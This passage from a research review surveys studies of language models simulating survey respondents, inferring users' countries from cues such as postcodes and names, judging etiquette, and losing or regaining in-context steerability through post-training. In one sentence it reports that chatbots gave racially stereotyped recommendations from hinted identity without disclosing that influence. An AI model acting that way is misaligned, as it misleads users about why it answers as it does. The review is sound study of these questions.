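Abels and colleagues varied how many people they simulated per country, from one to more than a hundred. The error fell quickly over the first few people and then levelled off. Each prompt still described only one person, so the improvement came from averaging over a more representative group, not from longer prompts.

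In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), each simulated person answers 100 questions, and the prompt includes up to three of that person's earlier answers. The model wrote those answers itself, so an untypical early answer could influence later ones in the way described in the previous section. The survey experiment by Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl remains the best source of evidence on larger numbers of real answers. All three models in that experiment predicted a person better from 11 answers than from 4.

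### Format changes and inconsistent answers

Survey answers from a language model can change for reasons unrelated to culture. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions from international surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the average answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between real countries.

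By comparison, the largest average gain Wedgwood and colleagues found from naming a country was 0.075. They used the same format with and without the country, so a constant bias, such as one towards the first option, would partly cancel out. But it would not cancel out between studies with different formats, which may be one reason those studies disagree about how well cultural prompting works.

The answer options also matter. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, it picked "no preference" in every comparison. When they removed that option, its choices seemed to favor some nationalities over others.

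They also tried to steer the five models towards 15 countries. With a written instruction, the average distance between two sets of model answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' real answers. With an optimised prompt that included example answers, it was 1.94 times. Part of this excess probably comes from comparing single answers with national averages, which tend to lie close together because individual differences cancel out. The drop suggests that examples made the models less erratic, although the second test used only half the questions.

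Rystrøm and colleagues measured the models' consistency directly. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, calculated the share in favour, and repeated this with different wordings. A correlation of 1 between the repeats would mean perfect consistency, and 0 would mean randomness. Repeated samples of real survey respondents had correlations between 0.66 and 0.84. The models' correlations were considerably lower, especially in languages other than English. The human samples were presumably small too, since large ones would agree almost perfectly, so the comparison is reasonably fair. A model's consistency predicted its cultural alignment better than its language ability did, so some apparent gains in alignment may come from less noisy answers.

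*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used a method from anthropology that estimates how much a group's members share the same beliefs. On World Values Survey questions for ten countries, models often either failed to form a coherent group or agreed with one another far more than real people do.

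## Cultural cues that models recognise but do not apply

Survey experiments usually name the country in the prompt. In ordinary conversation, users instead give cues such as a postcode, a currency or the name of a shop. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models act on such cues. The models usually inferred the user's country correctly but often answered in the wrong units for it. More cues improved the answers, but by less than they should have.

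### Two tasks from one conversation

The CAPRI dataset contains 4,992 short conversations in which a user asks a chatbot about an image. In one, the image shows a thermometer with both Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The chatbot asks for a name and phone number, and the user gives the name Antoine and a number in the French format. In the last message, the user asks for the temperature.

Each model has two separate tasks. In the first, it reads the conversation and names the user's country. In the second, it answers the user's question, and the answer counts as correct if the unit suits the user's country, so Antoine should get an answer in Celsius. The questions cover temperature, distance, speed, size and price. The users come from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Brazil, India, China, Japan, South Korea, Iran and Israel.

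Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each conversation with two blank slots, then filled them with cues for each country. The conversations have six levels of cue, from none to a direct statement such as "I am from France". The rest of the wording stays almost the same across countries, so the cues must cause any difference in a model's answers.

Miao and colleagues link the two tasks with a formula:

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) P(B | X)

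X is the conversation, y is the answer, and B is a country the user might come from. P(B | X) is the probability that the user comes from B given the conversation, and P(y | X, B) is the probability of the answer given the conversation and that country. The sum is over all countries.

### What the models inferred and what they answered

The study tested seven models that can read images: Llama 3.2 11B, two Qwen3-VL models, three Gemma 4 models and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without cues, they almost never named the right country, but a single cue raised their accuracy to about 80%. The share of answers in the right units started higher, between 30% and 60%, and rose much more slowly with more cues.

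Accuracy at choosing units started higher because eight of the ten countries use metric units for everything except prices, so a model can be right without knowing anything about the user. This should also make choosing units the easier task once there are cues, since a model that mistakes a Brazilian user for a French one should still answer in Celsius.

The prompt told the models to fit their answers to the user's cultural background, so unclear instructions can't explain the errors. Given a similar instruction, annotators who had lived in the user's country for at least five of the previous 15 years used the right units in 91.2% of 737 cases. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Miao and colleagues discarded annotators who got most of their answers wrong. Annotators from the other nine countries chose the right units only 75% of the time when answering American users.

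### How a model can know the country and get the unit wrong

Suppose a user with a Korean name and postcode asks for the price of a chair. A model gives South Korea a probability of 0.9 and the United States 0.1. If it always used the local currency, the probability of an answer in won would be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

Now suppose it uses won only 40% of the time for users it takes to be Korean, and dollars otherwise. The probability falls to

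0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36

This model will probably identify the user's country as South Korea if someone asks, but it will probably still give the price in dollars when the user asks for it.

The cues still help the model. Without them, it might have given South Korea a probability of 0.02 and won a probability of 0.008. If won is the right answer, the cues cut its log loss from 6.97 bits to 1.47. They would cut the loss of a model that always used the local currency from 5.64 bits to 0.15, leaving it 1.32 bits below the first model's. Deleting the added context would make the first model's prediction much worse, whereas it would improve a prediction on a rising history curve.

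The formula may not describe how real models answer, though. Without cues, the models tended to guess that the user was American, yet they answered in metric units. If they had relied on that guess, they would have used miles and Fahrenheit. They seem to have a default for units that is separate from their guess about the user.

For prices, the models defaulted to the dollar, which Gemini used every time it had no cues. Miao and colleagues suggest that this reflects the text models learn from. In a large text collection, they found 113 million mentions of "USD" and 58 million of all the other currencies in the study combined. When they translated 63 price conversations into Korean, French or Portuguese, Qwen3-VL 32B could easily tell the user's country from the language, but it still answered in dollars 29% of the time without other cues and 5% of the time with both.

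The models can match units to places. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025), seven open models chose which units to use for questions that named a place. They always used kilometres for distances between cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan, and used miles 73% of the time for American cities. The question named the place, so the models didn't have to connect it with something the user had mentioned earlier.

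### Telling the model to infer the country first

Miao and colleagues then told the models to reason about the user's background before answering. This largely closed the gap between naming the country and choosing the right units, especially in the larger models. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped much less.

Miao and colleagues found a possible explanation in the models' written reasoning, which they searched for passages that used the user's country to justify the choice of unit. With ordinary reasoning, 16% of answers from Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, contained such a passage. With the specific instruction, 37% did, compared with 93% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma and 97% for Qwen3-VL 32B. The true figures are probably higher, because the search missed some cases where a model made the connection without a word like "so" or "therefore".

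This remedy requires the prompt's writer to know that the user's country matters. Reasoning without that hint brings smaller gains on other cultural tasks. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez found in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (2025) that such reasoning moved GPT-4o's survey answers slightly closer to those of people in four countries.

Changing the unit can also make the number less accurate, which CAPRI doesn't measure. In Bui and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 out of 100 for accuracy on food prices per kilogram, but 29 on the same prices per pound. Step-by-step reasoning fixed most conversion errors in the largest models, but the longer answers cost up to 300% more.

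Models may also do better in later conversations if they write down what they have inferred. Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, had six small open models talk to a simulated character from one of five cultures. The character granted a request only if the model followed an unstated social norm. Models that wrote notes on the norms after each conversation sustained their learning better than models that reasoned afresh at every turn. However, the notes also drew on a judge's score for the conversation, so the improvement may not be entirely due to writing things down.

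Models sometimes act on cues when users might not want them to. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations to Americans whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. The chatbots did not disclose this influence. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' answers were more often correct for a culture when an English prompt named it than when only the prompt's language implied it. But naming the culture also made the answers more stereotyped.

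### Words for time and quantity

CAPRI also includes questions about expressions with no single right answer, such as whether a clock shows "afternoon" or "evening", or whether a basket holds "some" or "most" of the eggs. Miao and colleagues counted how often the answers differed between countries, across all 45 pairs. The answers differed more often as the cues accumulated, and more often still when the models reasoned about the user's background.

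Adding both cues changed few answers compared with a neutral conversation: 5.6% of Qwen3-VL 32B's, 8.5% of the largest Gemma model's and 7.9% of Gemini's. Many of Gemini's changes were also responses to the presence of a cue and had little to do with the particular culture. In one set of clock images, a single cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries.

Miao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's defaults are closest to Chinese usage, which would fit its Chinese developer, but the evidence is weak. Telling Qwen "I am from China" changed about 2 of 132 answers and the American equivalent changed about 5, a difference well within the margin of error.

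Gemini wrote all of CAPRI's dialogues, and real users may leave fewer or less obvious cues. The only closed model tested was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast, inexpensive model, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of December 2026. The dataset also treats each country as a single culture, which matters much more for manners than for currencies. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that people agreed least when they judged social situations set in their own country.

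### Judging manners with more and more context

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models apply cultural information to social situations. Its 2,633 stories cover etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael finishes all the food on his plate to show a friend how much he enjoyed it. The model must classify this as acceptable, unacceptable or neither, given one of three cues: the country (Egypt), the country and a general value (appreciating the host's effort), or the specific rule (leave a little food on the plate).

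The best models got 51% to 56% of the stories right when given only the country, and 59% to 63% when also given the value. When given the rule, GPT-4 reached 87.6% and Mistral 7B 81.8%, but GPT-4 had an advantage because a version of it wrote the stories. Two graduate students who saw the rules scored 95.6% on a sample of 480 stories. People from India, China and South Korea who were given the country and the value scored 91.6% on stories from their own countries, but there were only 36 of these. Rao and colleagues didn't test people with the country alone.

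*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) showed that the test's design accounts for part of the models' low score when they are given only the country. The right answer is "neither" when a story has nothing to do with the rule attached to it, but a model can't know this if the prompt leaves out the rule. These stories make up 30.5% of the corrected dataset, so a model that judged all the others correctly but never answered "neither" would score 69.5%.

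Singh and colleagues' results for two newer models make it possible to calculate accuracy without those stories:

| Stories judged correctly (%) | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, all stories | 65.3 | 71.5 | 92.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, without "neither" stories | 93.9 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all stories | 55.9 | 62.6 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without "neither" stories | 80.0 | 85.6 | 97.3 |

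Gemini did almost as well when given only the country as when given more information. GPT-5.6 Luna improved with each added piece of information, mainly because it recognised more violations of etiquette, rising from 62% of them with the country alone to 96% with the rule.

Singh and colleagues also asked the models only whether a rule applied to a story. Five small open models often confused this with whether the behaviour was acceptable. Gemma 4 E4B's rate of wrongly saying that a relevant rule didn't apply was 56 percentage points higher when the character had broken the rule than when the character had followed it. The difference fell to 15 points when the model wrote a short explanation before answering. For the two newer closed models, the difference was close to zero when they could see the rule.

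A model that gets a local norm wrong when given only a country name may lack information about the norm rather than fail to apply it. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with people's ratings of 150 situations in 90 societies. On average, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size.

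### Knowing a norm and following it

In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models' knowledge of taboos separately from their behaviour. They asked models directly about taboos, such as whether a green hat is a suitable gift for a Chinese man (it suggests that his wife is unfaithful). They also hid taboos in ordinary requests and had GPT-4o judge whether the replies were offensive.

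In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70.9% of the direct questions correctly but gave offensive replies to 87.0% of the hidden traps. The direct questions were yes-or-no, so some correct answers were probably guesses. If the model guessed whenever it didn't recognise a taboo, it recognised about 42% of them, and failure to recognise the taboo would explain offensive replies to about 58% of the traps. The remaining offensive replies suggest that it also failed to apply taboos it recognised. Reasoning slightly lowered Qwen3 14B's rate of offensive replies, from 72.5% to 67.0%.

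A similar correction largely removes the gap in another experiment. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 9,261 situations from 75 countries. When the country was named, the models chose the locally expected behaviour from two options in 76% to 87% of cases, but recommended it in their own words in only 58% to 75%. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests overstate how well models apply cultural knowledge in open-ended answers. But a model that knew the answer in half the cases and guessed in the rest would choose correctly 75% of the time. After correcting for guessing, the multiple-choice scores are 51% to 75%, about the same as the open-ended ones.

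The same experiment shows when more cultural context can do harm. The table gives the share of open-ended answers that matched the documented norm.

| Context in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

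True information helped at every step, but all three models predicted worse with a false norm than with no context. This is consistent with the rule that more evidence can't hurt an ideal predictor on average, because the researchers deliberately chose false statements. Trusting such statements is usually sensible if most of them are true.

The models still contained information that could have prevented these errors. Arif and colleagues found that Llama judged only 25.5% of situations correctly with the false norm added, even though it had judged all of them correctly from the country alone. When they blocked the model's attention to the false norm while it wrote its answer, the figure rose to 88.9%.

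How the prompt presented the norm also made a large difference. When it attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, no model got more than 7.5% of its answers right. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, the models got between 43% and 91% right. An error in an authoritative-looking profile or retrieved document could therefore do more damage than the same error in a casual remark.

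## How training weakens or restores the use of in-context examples

Training partly determines how much an interaction history can change a model's forecasts. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people better in the first round of the bargaining games, while base models did better once there was a history to use. Assistant training seems to weaken a model's use of in-context examples, but other kinds of training can strengthen it.

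### One good answer and many people

A base model learns from text by a huge number of people, and it usually has to predict the next words without knowing who is writing. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe its forecast as a mixture over possible writers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

As a conversation grows, it narrows down the writer's unstated traits, mood and aims, so the model's forecast of the next message becomes more specific to that person. Post-training makes the model's personality depend much less on the conversation, because an assistant is supposed to have one consistent voice.

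Post-training also concentrates probability on preferred answers. In one common form, developers reward good answers and penalise the model for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of this training is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) exp(βr(x, y))

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If one answer earns Δ more reward than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(βΔ). When βΔ is 7, an even choice becomes a preference of about 1,100 to 1.

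In the earlier example, people choose A either 80% or 20% of the time. Every B multiplies the odds that a person prefers B by four. A predictor that starts with even odds will favour B after seeing it once. A predictor that starts at 1,100 to 1 for A needs five Bs in a row to reach roughly even odds. Further Bs would still lead it to favour B, so a strong default would make error fall too slowly but wouldn't make it rise.

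Kang and colleagues compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, on five collections of conversations. Base models assigned about the same probability to people's messages as to their own, while post-trained models assigned a much lower probability to people's messages. In a trip-planning task, each simulated user had a list of private preferences, such as outdoor seating. People expressed 0.9 preferences per message on average, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. The range for post-trained models is somewhat inflated because they repeated the list's wording, which made their preferences easier to spot.

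The base models sometimes wandered off the subject, and Kang and colleagues warn that they may lose track of a person's aims in a long conversation. To address this, they had a base model write several candidate messages and a post-trained model choose one, which kept nearly all of the base models' variety.

### Base and post-trained models given the same examples

An example can show a model which task to do, such as translation, when the model already knows how to do it. An example can also give the model new information that should change its prediction, such as one person's opinions. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call the ability to use this new information "in-context steerability".

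They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many, the model sees some of a person's survey answers or ratings and predicts the next one. Other tasks involve random draws from an unknown distribution, or texts of one kind, such as poems in a particular form. They compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave each post-trained model the best of three prompt layouts. The table counts the comparisons in which post-training made a statistically significant difference.

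| Effect of post-training | Worse | No clear difference | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, free-text tasks | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Log loss, fixed answers, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss, fixed answers, Llama | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Accuracy, fixed answers | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Accuracy, general ability tests | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The last row covers ordinary tests with right answers, where post-training mostly did not hurt performance. The problem is therefore specific to examples that should change the model's predictions.

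Much of the rise in loss comes from overconfidence. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the base model's loss was 1.50 nats and the post-trained model's was 4.10, which is as bad as spreading probability evenly over 60 options. Accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.015 to 0.223. A correction like the one Abels and colleagues applied to survey forecasts could probably remove a large part of this loss, but it couldn't reverse the 35 drops in accuracy.

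If a strong default causes the gap between base and post-trained models, the gap should shrink as examples accumulate. Sorensen and colleagues' results can't show whether it does, because each is an average over every number of examples that fit within 1,024 tokens.

### Training on many people's answers

Sorensen and colleagues propose a training method called Spectrum Tuning as a remedy. Each training sequence contains a description of a task followed by examples in random order, and the model learns to predict every output. For the first output, it has only the description, so its best forecast covers the whole range of likely answers. It can predict later outputs better by learning from the earlier examples. One sequence in five leaves out the description, and in those sequences the model isn't trained to predict the first output. The model goes through the data only once, because repeated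 passes could make it overconfident.

The tuned models were trained from the base models and tested on tasks from sources not used in training. They had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was about the same in ten, higher in three and lower in two. On free text, they mostly matched the base models. Gemma's loss on the survey task was 1.36 nats. The method therefore matches the base models' steerability and improves the probabilities, but it rarely improves the model's top choice.

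Giving post-trained models the same training shows how much of the lost ability they can regain. The table gives average loss relative to the standard version of Spectrum Tuning, which scores 1.00.

| Relative loss | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Post-trained model | 2.62 | 1.30 |
| Post-trained model after Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 1.05 |

About 39,000 training sequences undid most of the damage, so post-training had probably suppressed the ability without erasing it.

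In a smaller test of steerability with 3,900 sequences, training on ordinary tasks with right answers lowered the multiple-choice loss to 1.03, the same as training on tasks about varied people. Part of the gain over base models therefore seems to come from learning the layout and the permitted answers. Without examples, base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers. Training on the tasks about varied people did help models match the spread of answers in a population.

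On general ability tests, the tuned models performed about as well as the base models and generally worse than the post-trained ones, so they are not a replacement for assistants.

### How the loss grows with training pressure

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models and measured their steerability during training, because comparing finished models can't show which part of post-training causes the harm. The questions were everyday decisions based on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, each offering two reasonable actions, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of one dimension.

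At each checkpoint, they described one side's principle in the prompt and told the model to follow it, then did the same for the other side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction both times. They tested on held-out questions, including all questions about work and family.

The models were highly steerable at the start. When trained only on the favoured answers, they chose the favoured side by default on nearly all test questions well before the end of the first pass through the data. Steerability declined as training continued. In the two methods that train on preferences between answers, it also declined when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the base model (a larger β in the formula above). When steering failed, the models gave the favoured answer regardless of the instruction. Steering worked for longer on free-form answers,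 and some checkpoints could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its answer from a list.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were unable to follow the instruction or refused to. They asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given principle, without asking them to adopt it. The models' ability to do this declined at about the same rate as their steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, they also couldn't match answers to principles. Refusal accounted for only a small share of the failures.

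Llama checkpoints with almost no steerability left recovered it after a small number of updates on these matching questions alone. Both matching and steering exceeded 90% on held-out questions, while the models largely kept their new default. A strong default and good steerability can therefore exist in the same model. The result doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the two prompts have nearly the same wording and the model may simply have learned to pay attention to the stated principle again.

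The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims. The prompts also stated the principle, so the models didn't have to infer it from a person's choices. The experiment is good evidence that training pressure can reduce steerability, but it doesn't show how much of the loss in commercial models comes from that pressure.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to limit the default itself. Developers choose a target mix of views, q, and penalise the model for departing from it. In theory, the resulting share of each view s is proportional to

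p(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α

where p is the mix that ordinary training would produce and α sets the influence of the target. If ordinary training gives one view 99% and the target is 50%, setting α to 0.5 gives that view about 91%. Early tests of a practical version moved the models' answers towards the target. Whether it also preserves steerability is still unknown.

### More examples and stronger defaults

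Adding more examples may not overcome a strong default. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving them from 0 to 16 examples. The targets ranged from broad ones, such as expressing autonomy, to very specific ones, such as using the word "self-authored". GPT-4.1 mini rated how well each reply met its target.

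A few examples brought most of the improvement for broad traits, and further ones added little. Additional examples were less useful for specific targets and sometimes lowered the rating. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model copies incidental features of the extra examples. An instruction to use a particular word already contains everything the model needs, so examples add little.

These curves cover only some of the targets. In the full results, giving three examples instead of none raised the ratings for the most specific targets in seven of nine combinations of model and domain, so such a small number typically did no harm. Also, unlike these prompts, a person's record doesn't state the right answer.

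Models can still do worse than human experts when examples carry most of the information. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 post-trained models 12 examples of how a Reddit community answers questions, then tested whether they could pick that community's answer to a new question. The best models were right about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for human experts. GPT-4o wrote both the examples and the answer key from real comments. The number of examples was fixed, so the test can't show whether more would have closed the gap.

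A stronger default is sometimes desirable. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put false statements such as "London is the capital of France" in the prompt in 19 different styles. They tested Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, each only on facts it got right without the false statement. Base models mostly followed the false statement at least as often as their post-trained versions did. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models also followed it less often than smaller ones.

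There were two exceptions. The post-trained Qwen3-8B accepted false statements 18.1% more than its base model. For the smallest Llama, expressions of certainty or doubt swayed the base model more, while claims attributed to a source swayed the post-trained model more.

Accepting a claim and learning about a person are different skills, so a model can be easy to persuade and still predict poorly from examples. Post-trained Qwen3 models generally followed false statements readily, yet the post-trained Qwen3-14B had a higher loss than its base model on every fixed-answer task in the Spectrum Tuning comparison.

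### Training on people's choices

Models not trained on user records often gained little from longer ones, as the results from Kuaishou and the shopping study showed. Centaur is a test of whether training on such records helps. Its dataset, Psych-101, contains choices from 60,092 participants, with each participant's complete session in one prompt. Binz and colleagues trained Llama to lower its cross-entropy only on the participants' responses, not on other text such as the instructions and feedback. They kept the original weights fixed and trained added weights equal to 0.15% of the total.

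Besides lowering the loss on the held-out 10% of participants from 0.58 to 0.44 nats, this training helped with experiments that were not in Psych-101:

| Loss (nats) | Llama | Centaur | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three slot machines | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.92 | 1.65 | not tested |

The slot-machine task was less new than it looks, because Psych-101 includes tasks with two machines and tasks with more than three.

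These scores are averages over whole sessions, so they don't show whether Centaur's advantage grows as a participant's record gets longer. Binz and colleagues also fitted the psychologists' models with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to each person through the record in its prompt. Psychologists' models fitted to each person's earlier choices might have come closer to Centaur's scores.

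Other criticism concerns what can be inferred from good predictions. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges Centaur's performance but raises theoretical concerns about treating a match in behaviour as a sign that the model works like a human mind. Binz and colleagues had themselves described turning Centaur into a theory as the next step, so their position is closer to this criticism than it may appear.

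They also showed how Centaur could help to find a theory even if it isn't a theory itself. In an experiment where people chose between products using expert ratings, a simple rule suggested by another language model fitted people's choices much worse than Centaur did. The researchers used the choices that only Centaur predicted well to revise the rule. The new rule fitted slightly better than Centaur, scoring 71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better, and people can read and test it.

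Psych-101 doesn't link participants across experiments, so a model can't learn from it how a person's gambling relates to their generosity. Asano and colleagues collected data from about 600 people, assigning each person six of 12 tasks. Their model, Cross-Centaur, learns to predict a person's choices in a task from a description of that task and the person's record in either the same task or another one. It starts from a smaller version of Centaur that the researchers built on Qwen3-8B.

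On held-out participants, with a record from a different kind of task, Cross-Centaur's loss was 0.03 to 0.08 nats lower than that of the untuned Qwen3-8B. Training on Psych-101 alone was less reliable. For two of the four kinds of task, it made these cross-task predictions worse than no training. Asano and colleagues also varied whose record Cross-Centaur received:

| Cross-Centaur's loss (nats) | No record | Stranger's record | Own record |
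|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.774 |
| Risk and delay | 0.889 | 0.858 | 0.790 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.780 |
| Social decisions | 1.125 | 1.119 | 1.065 |

The person's own record always gave the best predictions. A stranger's record also helped a little, so some of the benefit came from seeing how anyone behaves in such a task. That part was three quarters of the benefit for categories and estimates, but only a tenth for social decisions.

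Cross-Centaur's advantage was smaller on tasks the researchers left out of its training. It beat the smaller Centaur on nine of these 12 tasks, but by less than 0.01 nats on seven of the nine. These comparisons didn't vary the length of the record, so they don't show whether the gain grows with more history either.

### Training on people's messages

An older experiment did vary the amount of history. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, trained a model called HaRT to predict each word of a social media post from the earlier words and a summary of the user's previous posts:

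Pr(w_{t,i} | w_{t,1:i−1}, U_{1:t−1})

Here w_{t,i} is the i-th token in block t of the user's posts, and U is the summary, a list of numbers that the model updates after every block of 1,024 tokens. HaRT is based on GPT-2 and was trained on data from 96,000 Facebook and Twitter users.

On 2,000 new users, HaRT had a perplexity of 26.1, compared with 48.5 for a GPT-2 model tuned on the same posts, a gain of 0.89 bits per token. But the GPT-2 model had trained on single posts, while HaRT could also see earlier posts within the same block. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of the summary, or separate the benefit of knowing the user from that of having more text on the same subjects.

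Perplexity fell sharply when Soni and colleagues increased the history from two blocks to four, and fell by a smaller amount when they increased it to eight. They trained a separate model for each history length, as in Fathi's melody experiment, so the results don't show what happens when a single trained model receives a longer history.

Some of HaRT's advantage remained even without any history. In classifying people's stances on topics such as abortion and climate change, the tuned GPT-2 had an F1 score of 68.6. HaRT scored 70.8 with only the post and 71.1 when it also had the user's earlier posts. Most of that improvement came from what HaRT had learned in training, since the earlier posts added only 0.3 points.
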